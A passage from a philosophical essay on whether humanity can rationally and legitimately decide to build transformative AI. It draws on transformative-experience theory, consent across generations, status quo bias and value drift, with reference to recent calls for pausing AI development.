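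Somebody would have to hold the deposits and detect cheating, and detecting cheating might be hard. In a 2015 programming contest, people wrote software for an imaginary inspection of nuclear warheads. The code had to look honest to expert readers but give false results. The winning program let an object containing very little nuclear material pass as a warhead. Two countries inspecting each other's AI projects would have to worry about similar tricks.

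### Drifting

Ullmann-Margalit contrasted opting with *drifting*, in which a person goes on with her life and changes profoundly through steps that never seemed like big decisions. She may not notice this happening, whereas people who race know that they are racing. The German summary of her essay translates the word as *Getriebenwerden*, or "being driven", which suggests even less control.

Love often develops through steps that are not transformative on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that having coffee with a new acquaintance is not transformative, and neither is having dinner afterwards. Decades later, the two people may be closer than their earlier selves could have imagined. Carel and Kidd (2019) argue in *Expanding Transformative Experience* that many transformative experiences build up over long periods. The image of a single midnight offer is therefore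 misleading even for individuals.

Transformative AI could arrive the same way. A hospital might start using AI to read scans, a school might adopt an AI tutor, and a ministry might let AI draft its regulations. Each could go back to the old method at first. After twenty years, the hospital might have no radiologists left, and young people might find it odd that anyone had wanted a human teacher. Society would have been transformed without anyone deciding to transform it, and without a particular day on which people could have refused.

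The encyclopedia raises the question of whether each small step could be rational even if a single leap to the same place could not. The danger for a society is that it may judge each step by the values it holds at the time. If those values shift slightly with every step, it can approve each one and still end up somewhere it would have rejected at the start. Moving slowly also has an advantage, because people can learn from each step and sometimes turn back.

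### Whether anyone can decline

Many people have noticed where advanced AI might lead and objected, so humanity is no longer simply drifting towards it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it, which corresponds to choosing "later" in the voting example.

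The institute also published a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought that developers should either hold off on superhuman AI until it was provably safe and controllable or never build it, while 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute was not neutral, but the result is reasonable evidence that most Americans opposed building such AI immediately. It is weaker evidence of what they wanted instead, because the 64% combines people who would accept it once it was proven safe and controllable with people who never wanted it built. Respondents might also have answered differently if waiting meant letting another country build it first.

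Calls for restraint continued in 2026 with a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July and an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September. The essay, by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

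Developers in either version of the race might behave like this. A company would give up little of its lead by admitting evaluators, but could lose a great deal by slowing down alone. If the companies lack only trust in each other, evaluators could help by confirming that a rival was keeping its word. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat. One large developer that keeps racing could be enough to keep the others racing too.

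On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. This is discouraging because the American government could have made it binding on American companies. An agreement between the United States and China would be harder to enforce, since no government has authority over both countries.

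A single company can hold back for a while, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training, but others can carry on. Humanity as a whole may still be able to decline to build transformative AI. Scientists first warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and it took governments thirteen years to agree to restrict them in the Montreal Protocol. But manufacturers could replace those chemicals fairly cheaply, and no country expected the chemicals to decide the balance of power.

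### Choosing for other people

A government or company that could decide to build transformative AI might still have no right to do so. People generally accept that an adult may transform her own life, even unwisely, but building transformative AI would transform everyone else's life too.

In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) asks when it is permissible to interfere with another person's transformative choice. In one case, Siavash is thinking of leaving a well-paid job to become a teacher, and his friend Shireen considers trying to stop him. She cannot simply appeal to his interests, because neither of them knows what he will care about as a teacher, and it seems arbitrary to favour either his present or his future interests. Akhlaghi concludes that Siavash has a right to find out for himself who he will become, and that others have a duty not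 to interfere.

The duty is stronger when more of the person's identity is at stake. Interfering with someone's decision to go to university requires a better reason than interfering with her decision to try her first cheeseburger. Other considerations can outweigh the duty, and Akhlaghi thinks people may certainly stop someone who wants to discover who he would become by going on a killing spree. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) rejects his account, arguing that it handles what people cannot know beforehand no better than its rivals do.

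Even if the right exists, it would not entitle AI developers to find out what humanity could become. Akhlaghi bases the right on the value of making oneself, but developers would be remaking other people. He also limits it to transformations people undergo voluntarily. The University of Cambridge's account of his work mentions children whose parents' divorce forces a transformation on them. Most of humanity would be in a similar position if a few companies built transformative AI.

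Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, defends the opposite right, the right to refuse a transformative experience. He imagines a seventeen-year-old, Samuel, who has enough credits to skip his last year of school. His parents would wrong him by forcing him to start university early, even if starting early would make him happier. His own decisions have helped make him who he is, and he is entitled to stay that way for now. Silver allows that morality may sometimes require people to give up this right. In his version of the film *The Terminator*, a visitor from the future asks Sarah Connor to have the child who will save humanity. Perhaps she should agree, but demanding it would still wrong her.

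People who are content with life as it is seem to have a similar complaint against those who want to build transformative AI, but this complaint cannot amount to a veto. Reformers who abolished slavery were right to transform the lives of slaveholders without their permission. A ban on AI would also prevent some people from living the lives they wanted. Siavash can become a teacher while Shireen keeps her job in the city, but two people who disagree about transformative AI have to live in the same world. Rights over one's own life do not settle who may decide about the conditions everybody shares. People need a political procedure for making that decision, and it must be one that those who lose can accept.

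No procedure can obtain the consent of people not yet born. The closest personal case may be parents deciding whether their deaf child should have cochlear implants, devices that provide a sense of hearing. Children ideally receive the implants before age three, so their parents have to decide for them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the choice may determine whether a child grows up mainly among deaf or hearing people, and each community offers things the other cannot. Whichever life the child leads, she may be unable to imagine the other well enough to judge which would have been better.

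Refusing to build transformative AI would not solve the problem of consent. People born into a world without it would not have agreed to live without it, just as a child who grows up without an implant has not agreed to go without one. The lack of consent gives whoever decides a reason to take special care, but it does not favour either building or refusing.

The comparison fails because AI developers lack the authority that parents have. Parents have a recognized responsibility for their own child, whom they usually love and have to live with afterwards. AI developers have no such relationship with future generations, and they may profit from the choice. Parents also decide one family at a time, so deaf and hearing communities can continue alongside each other, whereas transformative AI might change every community.

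Another difficulty is that the choice would affect who is born. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A parent who chooses an embryo that will become a person with monthly migraines over one that will not seems to do something wrong, but the child cannot complain that she would otherwise have been healthier, because she would not have existed. AI would influence where people worked, whom they met and when they had children, so after a few generations the world with AI and the world without it might have no inhabitants in common. Later people with lives worth living could then hardly say that the choice had made them worse off, even if it had been a terrible one.

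### How a civilization replaces its members

Philosophers disagree about whether a transformative experience replaces a person. On one view, the earlier self ceases to exist. On another, the person remains the same human being but has a new practical identity, made up of their preferences, goals and outlook. In a civilization, some people are literally replaced, as they die and others are born.

In a population with a constant number of births where everyone lives to exactly 80, seven-eighths of the people alive ten years after a decision would have been alive when it was made. After 40 years the proportion would be half, and after 80 years zero. If AI changed human values within ten years, it would mostly change people who could have taken part in the decision, much as a personal choice changes the person who makes it. If the change took 80 years, the people who made the decision would be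 choosing entirely for others. A slower change gives people more time to think and correct mistakes, but fewer of those who started it live with the result.

A civilization can survive such turnover. Sandberg suggests that Japan arguably remained the same civilization after the Meiji Restoration of 1868 transformed its society. Its institutions changed but stayed coherent enough for people to keep acting together. In this sense humanity could remain the same civilization after transformative AI, but that would not mean its later members had consented to the choice its earlier members made.

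Assadi points out that powerful AI systems with fixed goals, or leaders who never aged, could stop values from changing as generations replace each other. Humanity might then gain much more control over its future, but one generation would exercise that control on behalf of all later ones. If that generation fixed its values before building transformative AI, it would know less about living with the technology than any later generation.

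## What cannot be known before building

Even a world assembly with the power to decide about transformative AI would have to decide before anyone had lived with it. Paul's argument about parenthood suggests that this ignorance could make a rational decision impossible. A couple considering children can at least talk to parents, but humanity has no earlier civilization to ask about life after transformative AI.

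### The argument for a civilization

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, break Paul's argument into premises in order to attack it. Adapted to humanity, the premises are:

- Building transformative AI might give people experiences of a kind that nobody has had.
- Nobody can know what such experiences are like before having them.
- People who don't know what an experience is like cannot rationally judge how good it would be to have.
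- People who cannot judge this cannot rationally choose between building transformative AI and not building it.

Humanity has no experiences beyond those of individual people, so the argument has to concern billions of separate lives, which AI might change in very different ways. Some of these lives would plausibly be of a kind nobody has lived before, since nobody has grown up among minds far more capable than any human's, or in a society that needed no human work.

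But almost any decision might lead to a new kind of experience. Dougherty and colleagues imagine that Mary, the colour scientist, has left her room and someone asks her on a date. Accepting might eventually make her a parent, so by Paul's reasoning she could not rationally accept. Refusing to build transformative AI has the same problem, because nobody has lived in the year 2100 without it either. Humanity cannot keep the present in the way that a couple who stay childless can keep a life they know fairly well.

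### Imagining life with AI

Some philosophers deny that parenthood is so hard to imagine. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) argues that helping to raise a much younger sibling gives a person some idea of what it is like. Amy Kind argues that imagination is a matter of degree, so someone with a good imagination could start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining having a child.

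People could try to imagine life with transformative AI by drawing on lives that some have already lived. Heirs have not needed a salary, and the very rich have had doctors, lawyers and tutors on call. Someone could combine these lives and imagine everyone having them.

Some evidence suggests that people are better at this than Paul expects. Villiger's 2024 survey cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. But researchers can only check such predictions for events that people go on to experience. Someone predicting how she will feel about a first child has usually known parents all her life, while nobody has known anyone who lived with transformative AI.

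Extrapolating from individual lives also leaves out what happens when everybody's life changes at once. An heir who paints all day lives among people who have jobs, and some of them may envy her or buy her paintings. It is hard to say how she would feel about painting if nobody had to work. Nomy Arpaly blames failures of this kind on details that never occur to people, such as the fact that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach.

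According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that if raising a sibling really taught Harman what parenthood is like, she had already gone through the transformation, and having a child would not be transformative for her. Whether an experience is transformative may therefore depend on who has it. If AI arrived slowly, each generation might find the next step easy to imagine, even if the first generation could not have imagined the last step.

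Imagination is least useful for experiences such as gaining a new sense. People could find some reasonable comparisons in existing lives if AI mostly changed work and wealth, but there might be none if it led people to alter their own minds.

### The Mystery Closet

Dougherty and colleagues accept that people cannot fully know what a new experience is like, but they argue that people can often judge its value anyway. In their example, Mary reads about the Mystery Closet, a fairground attraction that gives customers an experience almost none of them have had before. Thousands have gone in, all say the experience was very valuable, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she would clearly be rational to go in.

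Testimony is one of three sources of evidence they describe. Another is behaviour. Anyone watching a dog race around a beach can tell that it is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. The third is similarity. If Mary hates anchovies and soy sauce, and reads that Vegemite is also very salty and savoury, she can expect to dislike it.

Transformative AI is like a Mystery Closet that nobody has entered, so there is nobody who has been inside to question or watch. Everybody would have to enter together, and they might not be able to leave. People can only judge what it would be like by its similarity to what they already know, which works best for extreme outcomes. People who have never been tortured know that torture would be terrible, and they can know equally well that life in a vast prison run by AI would be terrible. They have much less evidence for comparing a comfortable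 life without work to their current lives.

Paul concedes that one kind of testimony would help. If a perfect physical duplicate of a woman had a child and told her how to value the experience, she could use that value in her calculation. The equivalent for humanity would be a duplicate Earth that had already built transformative AI. But even its inhabitants might mislead us. Harman discusses how parents, when researchers ask whether having children made their lives better, may instead answer whether they are glad their children exist. People on the other Earth might likewise be glad of the world that contained everyone they loved, without having compared it with any alternative.

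Dougherty and colleagues also think that Paul's examples mix two kinds of ignorance. A person going for a walk under a grey sky doesn't know whether she will come home wet or dry, but she knows what both are like. Decision theory is meant for this kind of ignorance, in which people don't know *which* experience they will have. Much of the uncertainty about AI is similar. People don't know whether AI will bring plenty or dictatorship, but they know enough about both to want one and fear the other.

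They still need probabilities, and there may be too little evidence to estimate them. Dougherty and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody could say with any precision how likely the next object is to be toothpaste.

Some philosophers think that people in this position should use a range of probabilities, which may not be enough to decide. Suppose that life with AI would be worth 10 if AI turns out well and 0 if it doesn't, that life without it would be worth 5, and that the evidence only narrows the chance of a good outcome to between 30% and 80%. The expected value of building AI is then between 3 and 8. That range includes 5, so the calculation doesn't show which option is better. Dougherty and colleagues point out that thin evidence is a familiar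 problem with no special connection to transformative experience, but it is still a severe problem for humanity.

### Farming, industry and the choice of comparison

The agricultural and industrial revolutions are the obvious precedents, but they provide little basis for estimating probabilities because there are only two of them and their results differed. Farming made life worse for the first farmers, while average life expectancy has more than doubled since 1800. How good a transformation looks also depends on when people judge it. Farming looked much worse after a thousand years than it does now that it feeds eight billion people.

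Sarah Moss, a philosopher who works on knowledge of probabilities, raises a further difficulty. She argues that people know a probability only if they can rule out belonging to a group for which it is different, which she calls an *alternative reference class*. The encyclopedia illustrates this with childbirth. Suppose half of all women who give birth describe the experience as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one does not have a 50% chance of a miraculous experience. A woman who has not decided doesn't know that she has a 50% chance either, because she might belong to the group that declines.

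The two earlier revolutions may be a poor guide to this one, because in both of them landowners and employers still needed human labour. Industrial workers eventually used this need to win higher wages and the vote. If AI did nearly all the work, people might be in a position more like that of horses in the twentieth century. Cars and tractors replaced them, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than four-fifths between 1915 and 1960. Demand for horses had previously risen as economies grew, so an economist who used that history to predict the effects of the engine would have been badly wrong.

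People, unlike horses, own machines and elect governments. This is a good reason for optimism, but it comes from thinking about institutions and how long they would last, not from counting past revolutions.

History is also a poor guide to the risk of extinction. Only a species that has survived can study its past, so its historians will find that it survived every earlier revolution, however dangerous those revolutions were. Humanity's survival of the agricultural and industrial revolutions is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

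Pettigrew, another philosopher who works on decision theory, argues that Moss's argument fails even as a defence of Paul. The argument would help Paul only if people should not act on probabilities they do not know, and that principle seems too strict for AI. Humanity doesn't know the relevant probabilities for either option, so the principle would rule out both building AI and refusing to build it. People can still use history to learn why things went well or badly, such as what allowed workers to share in the gains from industry, but they cannot get the relevant probabilities from it.

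### When one stake decides

Sometimes one known fact is important enough to make the unknown experience irrelevant. Rachel McKinnon gives the example of gender transition. Before transitioning, many trans people suffer from severe depression and are at risk of suicide. Such a person may not know what life after transition will be like, but she knows that her present life is unbearable, and this can make it rational to transition. Villiger generalizes the idea in *A rational route to transformative decisions*, arguing that knowing the familiar alternative well can be enough to settle a choice.

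The argument supports building AI only if life without it would be intolerable. That might be true for somebody with a fatal disease that AI could cure, but most people are not in that position. The argument is more commonly made against building AI, because AI might kill everyone. Nobody would experience extinction, so people can judge it without knowing what it would be like.

Whether this risk settles the matter depends on its size and on how good life with AI could be. Let *p* be the probability that building AI causes extinction, V the value of life with AI if humanity survives, and N the value of life without AI. If extinction is worth 0 and refusing carries no such risk, building is better only if

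(1 − p) · V > N

Suppose that N is 6 and that no life can be worth more than 10. If *p* is above 40%, refusing is better whatever V is, because the expected value of building is less than 0.6 × 10 = 6. If *p* is 10%, building is better only if V is above about 6.7, so the choice depends on V, which is unknown. If there is no limit to how good life could be, the choice depends on V for any *p* below 100%.

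Paul accepts that known stakes can sometimes settle a choice. If the Australian tourist industry paid foreigners a large sum to try Vegemite, they could rationally do it for the money. She doubts that this often happens in important decisions. A high enough risk of extinction could settle whether to build transformative AI, but a moderate risk would not without further assumptions about V. People also disagree about whether the risk is high or moderate.

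### Asking AI for the answer

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI advice cannot make a transformative choice rational, because the relevant data do not exist. He holds that this is true even of an ideal AI that draws the right conclusions whenever it has the data. He accepts that AI advice can help in other cases, for instance by telling someone who is wondering whether to try shellfish that about 3% of people are allergic to it. If he is right, people who cannot predict how good life with transformative AI would be cannot make the choice rational by asking the AI they already have.

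Developers can train a system to predict whether prisoners will reoffend using records of who did. Predicting how much someone would value parenthood would likewise require records of how much parents valued it. Utilities can't provide these records unless one person's can be compared with another's on a common scale. Developers could instead ask parents to rate the experience from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", but parents may understand these words differently, and liking something is only part of valuing it.

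AI could also predict people's choices without considering their values, as Netflix does when it recommends films based on what a customer has watched. This does not help someone decide whether to become a parent, because people who chose to have children did not know which option was better for them, so their choices do not reveal it. Villiger also mentions that such systems can become more accurate by changing people's tastes to fit their predictions, since people tend to grow fond of what they see often. That would be a serious danger if people were asking AI whether they wanted more AI.

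More personal data would not remove the need to generalize from other people's lives. Some bioethicists have proposed a system that would read an unconscious patient's emails and social media posts to work out which treatment she would want. Villiger imagines consulting such a system about having a child. The data might show that a woman often watches videos of babies, but this predicts nothing without a generalization, such as that people who watch more of these videos value parenthood more.

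The system could instead look for a generalization in her own life, which might be that she has always got more value out of the options she wrote about most warmly. But none of those options was parenthood, and if she cannot know its value beforehand, writing warmly about it is poor evidence that she would value it.

Villiger concludes that both ways of using AI to predict what parenthood would be worth to a prospective parent have a flaw. The prediction can be based on what parenthood was worth to people like her, which relies on values that are not her own, or on her own values, which are not about parenthood. If the two predictions disagreed, she would not know which to trust.

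He then supposes that AI could somehow predict everything accurately. She might still feel that the mother she would become was a stranger. She could chat with a "digital twin", a model of herself adjusted by developers to simulate parenthood, but the twin would never have had a child. She would probably learn more from a real mother who used to be like her. She also could not learn from AI's predictions how much weight to give her present preferences against her later ones, because that is a question about what she ought to do.

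Humanity's dilemma is worse in one respect. The woman can at least get a prediction about parenthood based on other people's lives, but there are no other civilizations from which AI could learn about life after transformative AI, so it would have to extrapolate from what people have valued in other circumstances. A country that automated most of its work early could provide some data, but its people, like the heir, would still be living alongside a world where others worked. Data on life after everyone's work had been automated would come too late to inform the choice.

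In another respect, the dilemma matters less for a government than for a couple. Paul and Villiger object that predictions describe the average member of a group and not the person who is choosing. This is a drawback for a couple, but a government deciding for millions of people mostly wants to know about the group. If it could learn that 70% of people would flourish and 10% would be miserable, it could take this into account without knowing who they were. It is also odd to demand that officials imagine a future for themselves before choosing it for others. Most people would think less of a health minister who ignored the statistics and instead imagined how she would feel if she were ill. Dougherty and colleagues argue that even a couple who rely on other people's reports are not being inauthentic, since they are still trying to satisfy their own desires.

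Villiger's assumption of an ideal AI is harder to accept when humanity is choosing, because the companies that supply the advice might also profit from building transformative AI. His point about weighting earlier and later preferences applies unchanged to humanity, since even a perfect forecast of how people in 2100 would feel could not settle whose preferences should count.

AI could help most with possibilities that nobody has considered. Villiger thinks it can make people aware of outcomes they would otherwise miss, just as it already suggests new drugs for chemists to test.

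### Judging from outside

Paul's argument concerns what a future would be like to live in, but much of what matters about AI can be assessed without that experience. Observers can count deaths and find out whether people are able to vote, change jobs or criticize their rulers, and how wealth and power are distributed. Nobody knows how transformative AI would affect these things, but this is ignorance about which future will happen, and people can reduce it by testing AI systems and studying institutions.

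Most of the case for caution rests on the risks of extinction, tyranny and the loss of political power. Much of the case for building rests on benefits such as cures for diseases and an end to poverty. What life with AI would be like matters most if those dangers are avoided and those benefits achieved. Even if AI left everyone alive, free and well provided for, people would still disagree about whether a life without necessary work, and perhaps with AI for company, was better than the lives they have now. Paul's argument is strongest here. Enthusiasts who want to build AI because such a life would be blissful and critics who want to stop it because such a life would be empty are both claiming to know something they cannot know.

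Villiger has defended Paul's view that the unknown value of an experience could always outweigh what people do know. This is plausible when the same person is both harmed and benefited. A mother may decide that the joy of having a child made up for her lost sleep and career. But if AI killed or enslaved some people and made life marvellous for the rest, the people who enjoyed the benefits would not be the ones who were harmed. Someone who simply adds up everyone's welfare might accept this, but on many other moral views no amount of joy for the survivors would justify it. In a collective choice, deaths, freedom and justice should therefore usually count for more than guesses about what the future would feel like.

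These matters are easier to investigate, but people may still disagree about how to judge them. A woman in 2100 might let AI choose her home, her friends and her vote. If she could take back these decisions whenever she liked but never wanted to, she might consider herself perfectly free. Many people today would say she had given her freedom away, even if they agreed with her about every fact of her life.

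## Judging by present values

The woman in 2100 who lets AI choose her home, her friends and her vote thinks she is free, but many people today would disagree. The simplest way to settle such disagreements is to call a choice rational if it serves the values that the choosers hold when they make it, whatever they or their successors think of it later.

In terms of expected utility, the choosers calculate with u_before and leave out u_after. In the example of the three groups, people now score building transformative AI 3 and not building it 6, so they should not build it. People who grew up with AI would score building 9, but their approval matters only as much as people today care about it. (People today may care a lot, since their values include what they want for their grandchildren and for strangers.)

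### No other values to act from

The main argument for this standard is that people have no other values to act from. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, develops it from an example by Thomas Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but expects to value security, status, wealth and tranquillity in twenty years. He could treat both sets of values as tastes and plan for both, like someone who dislikes olives but plants an olive tree because she expects to like them one day. He would then have to think twice before signing a petition that might embarrass his middle-aged self. But if he believes that status and wealth are worthless, weighing the two sets equally would mean giving what he thinks worthless as much weight as what he thinks worthwhile.

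Parfit compares this with belief. A person can say that the earth is round although she used to think it was flat, but she cannot honestly say that it is round and that she does not believe it. Similarly, someone who wants to follow the right values can only follow the ones that seem right to her now.

She may expect to grow wiser. Parfit replies that if she can predict a particular change of mind and thinks it will be an improvement, she has in effect already changed her mind. Someone convinced that people in 2100 will be right to care less about skilled work can care less about it now. This reply works only for changes she can predict. If she expects to grow wiser without knowing how, she cannot adopt the wiser view in advance, and she has a reason to avoid choices that would stop her from acting on it later.

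It may also seem arrogant to assume that one's current values are the right ones. Parfit takes this worry seriously, but he points out that if a person has no reason to think she is more likely to be right now than in twenty years, she may also have no reason to think she is more likely to be right than other sensible people. In that case, she should give their values equal weight too. This reply works less well for humanity, because the later people are other people. If the worry is sound, it supports considering the values of those who would live with AI and, equally, of those who would live without it.

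### The Russian's promise

Another argument is that later people may betray what mattered to earlier ones. In Parfit's story, a young Russian socialist signs a document that will automatically give his land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

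Normally, someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. An exception is when his judgement is clouded, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to keep from him, but the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. He also couldn't have worded the promise so that his later change of mind wouldn't count, just as a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order can still order them to retreat. His wife can consider herself bound only if she thinks the young man she married has, in a sense, ceased to exist, and the man now asking has no authority to release her.

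Most readers sympathize with the wife, but perhaps only because they admire the young man's generosity. Suppose instead that he is a proud landlord who fears that university will turn him into a socialist, and makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away. Twenty years later he begs her to let him do it. Many people who admired the first wife's loyalty would want the second wife to give in. If so, their sympathy in the original story came less from the authority of the earlier self than from their own opinion of his ideals.

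According to psychological research described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people see changes in morality and personality as the most drastic a person can undergo, and unwelcome changes as more drastic than welcome ones. So when people today say that a society transformed by AI would no longer be *us*, they may partly be expressing dislike of it.

The story does show why a promise of later happiness may not persuade anyone now. The encyclopedia describes a similar argument by Chan about Pascal's Wager, in which an unbeliever tries to acquire faith in the hope of infinite happiness. If faith would make him a different person in the sense that matters for self-interest, the happiness would go to someone else. People today could reply to an AI enthusiast that the blissful people of 2100 will not be them. They might still want to benefit those people, but out of generosity rather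 than self-interest.

### What earlier generations would have refused

If every generation had judged change by its own values and been able to stop it, people today would lack much that they value. The philosopher Regina Rini observed in a 2015 guest post on a philosophy blog that majority views of interracial and same-sex relationships had reversed within the lifetimes of many of her readers. Those readers' great-grandparents might well have prevented this change if they could have.

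Defenders of present values can answer that they never claimed earlier generations were right, and that by present values it is fortunate those generations did not get their way. This position is consistent, but someone in 1800 could have said the same about 1600. Whether the changes in values since then are evidence that later people judge better is a separate question. The history at least makes it unlikely that the present generation is the first to have got everything right.

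People can accept this without giving up any particular conviction. Suppose someone holds twenty moral convictions and is 95% sure of each. If the errors are independent, the probability that all twenty are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. She has good reason to act on each conviction, but if she fixed them all forever, she would probably be preserving a mistake. Rini similarly argues that people may be sure enough about some moral questions to want to bind the future, but that it would be unreasonable to be so sure about all of them. She doubts, for instance, that anyone could settle today what people should think about copying and remixing in media that won't exist for another century.

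### The reversal test

People may also favour present values simply because they are used to them. Psychologists call an irrational preference for the existing state of affairs *status quo bias*. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the other group, 58.3% chose to keep their own service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. Similarly, the later people in the example of the three groups mostly approve of whichever world they live in.

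Bostrom and Ord devised their test for arguments against raising human intelligence, but it can be adapted to values:

1. Someone thinks that a change in one direction would be bad. She fears, say, that AI will make people care less about making their own decisions.
2. She considers the opposite change, in which people come to care more about this than they do now.
3. If she thinks that this would be bad too, she has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it.
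4. If she has no good explanation, she should suspect that she prefers the present level because it is the present one.

The reasoning is that only a few of the many possible levels can be better than the levels just above and below them, so it would be a coincidence if society were already at one of them. She may also pass the test easily. If she thinks people already defer too much to experts and algorithms, she would welcome the opposite change, so her fear of AI is not a preference for things as they are.

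Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations she might offer. First, evolution may already have found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. But human values developed in conditions that AI would change, and evolution favours reproduction rather than good lives. Second, the disruption of changing may outweigh the benefits, which could justify Americans in keeping miles and pounds, although the disruption happens once and the benefits may last. Third, she could say that creating people with better lives does not benefit anyone who already exists. Fourth, she could appeal to risk, which is more persuasive for AI because the change would be irreversible. Bostrom and Ord reply that the unknown includes benefits as well as dangers. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people.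 The tribe could hardly have foreseen benefits such as poetry or humour.

They add a *double reversal test* to take account of such explanations. Suppose a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, and people use a permanent gene therapy to make up for it. Years later the poison disappears, which will leave people more intelligent than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to prevent this, which suggests that using the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

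The same story works for tolerance. If an epidemic made people less tolerant and a treatment offset this, few would want to undo the treatment's effect once the epidemic had passed and left people more tolerant than before. The story works much less well for independence. Suppose a chemical made people crave independence more, AI companions offset the craving, and the chemical then disappeared, leaving people more submissive than they are today. Many would want to undo the companions' effect. The double test therefore favours changes in values that people already regard as improvements.

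The test is less effective for values for a deeper reason. It would be a coincidence if people happened to have the best possible level of intelligence, but it is unsurprising if they rate their present values highly when they use those same values to judge them. This explains why people prefer their present values without showing that they are right to, since people in any century could have given the same explanation. People also don't always rate their own values highly. For example, a man who cares too much about money may know it and wish he cared less.

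Bostrom and Ord admit that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, since the best level is more likely to lie somewhere within a wide range than a narrow one. Someone can welcome a little more or a little less independence and still reasonably reject both extremes. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord claim, and that they overlook another way to meet the burden of proof. The test gives people a good reason to examine their attachment to particular values, but it cannot show that transformative AI would improve those values.

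### Power over successors

Anyone who fixes the values of later generations exercises power over them. In *The Abolition of Man*, a set of lectures from 1943, the writer C. S. Lewis imagined a generation that could make its descendants whatever it pleased. Lewis argued that this would give a few people in that generation power over everyone born after them, rather than giving humanity power over itself. Those later people would be weaker than their ancestors, however advanced their machines. Until then, each generation had been able to undo some of what the previous one had done.

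Lewis also asked how the people with this power, whom he called Conditioners, would choose what kind of conscience to produce in their descendants. A sense of duty could not guide them, because they would also be deciding whether people should continue to have one. He expected them to follow whatever impulse was strongest.

This part of Lewis's argument gives some support to judging by present values. He thought that traditional teachers, who passed on a morality they were themselves subject to, were doing something quite different from Conditioners. People who refuse to build AI because they believe independence really matters are acting from within their values, as those teachers did. A company that treats human values as a product to design is closer to what he feared. But a generation that sincerely believed in its values and made them impossible to question would still have the power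 he objected to.

Rini sees a case for guiding later generations, who will have to finish projects such as ending racism and may benefit from a head start. However, the people best placed to use powerful new tools for shaping values would probably be those who benefit from existing arrangements, and they might produce citizens less willing to question those arrangements. She adds that later generations could rightly resent the influence even if they could not escape it.

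The same worry arises if the successors are machines. Rini (2017), in *Raising good robots*, imagines robots that protect sofas as carefully as people protect babies. She also imagines a driverless public car that swerves to avoid killing three children in the road, drowning the two it is taking to school. If morality is the same for all rational beings, the robots might understand it better than people do. If it depends on a creature's nature, robots may need a different morality from ours. Either way, Rini thinks people would probably see only decline and switch the machines off. In an interview with YFile, York University's news site, she suggests that a self-aware robot might wonder why it should live by a moral code designed to serve somebody else.

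Anyone who judges by present values risks rejecting an improvement she cannot recognize. But, as Rini accepts, the machines might also be heading for moral disaster, and people could not tell which was happening. Trusting the machines would mean accepting the disaster as readily as the improvement. Even refusing to build AI would influence people's successors, but people can avoid making their influence impossible to escape, and many people's present values already give them a reason to do so.

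### Values that drift anyway

Values would keep changing even if humanity refused to build AI. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that they have always drifted and that, even without AI, there is no obvious limit on how far they could go. Even if parents passed on their values perfectly, the values of people with more children would become more common.

In the example, people now score a world without AI at 6, but they may be picturing descendants who think much as they do. Suppose that there is a probability *q* that, without AI, values will drift so far that people now would score the result only 2. The expected score for not building is then

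6(1 − q) + 2q = 6 − 4q

Building scores 3, so not building remains better unless *q* is above 75%. This assumes that the 3 already accounts for any drift that would happen with AI. If it does not, that score should also be lower. Even if some drift is unavoidable, there can still be good reason not to add to it, so the choice depends on how much drift AI would add and in which direction.

Hanson goes further in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He regards future AIs as humanity's descendants rather than rival aliens, and thinks people who fight them for being strange are making an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection favours those who favour their descendants. This argument is much less convincing than the point about drift. Even if AIs count as descendants, the fact that natural selection favours something is not a reason to value it. Selection may have favoured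 cruelty at times, as Bostrom and Ord note, but that would not justify cruelty.

Value drift could even give people who judge by present values a reason to build AI. If they expect to eventually lose everything they care about, they may want a machine powerful enough to prevent that. They would then be trying to lock in their values, and Lewis's complaint about power would fully apply to them.

### What people now value about change

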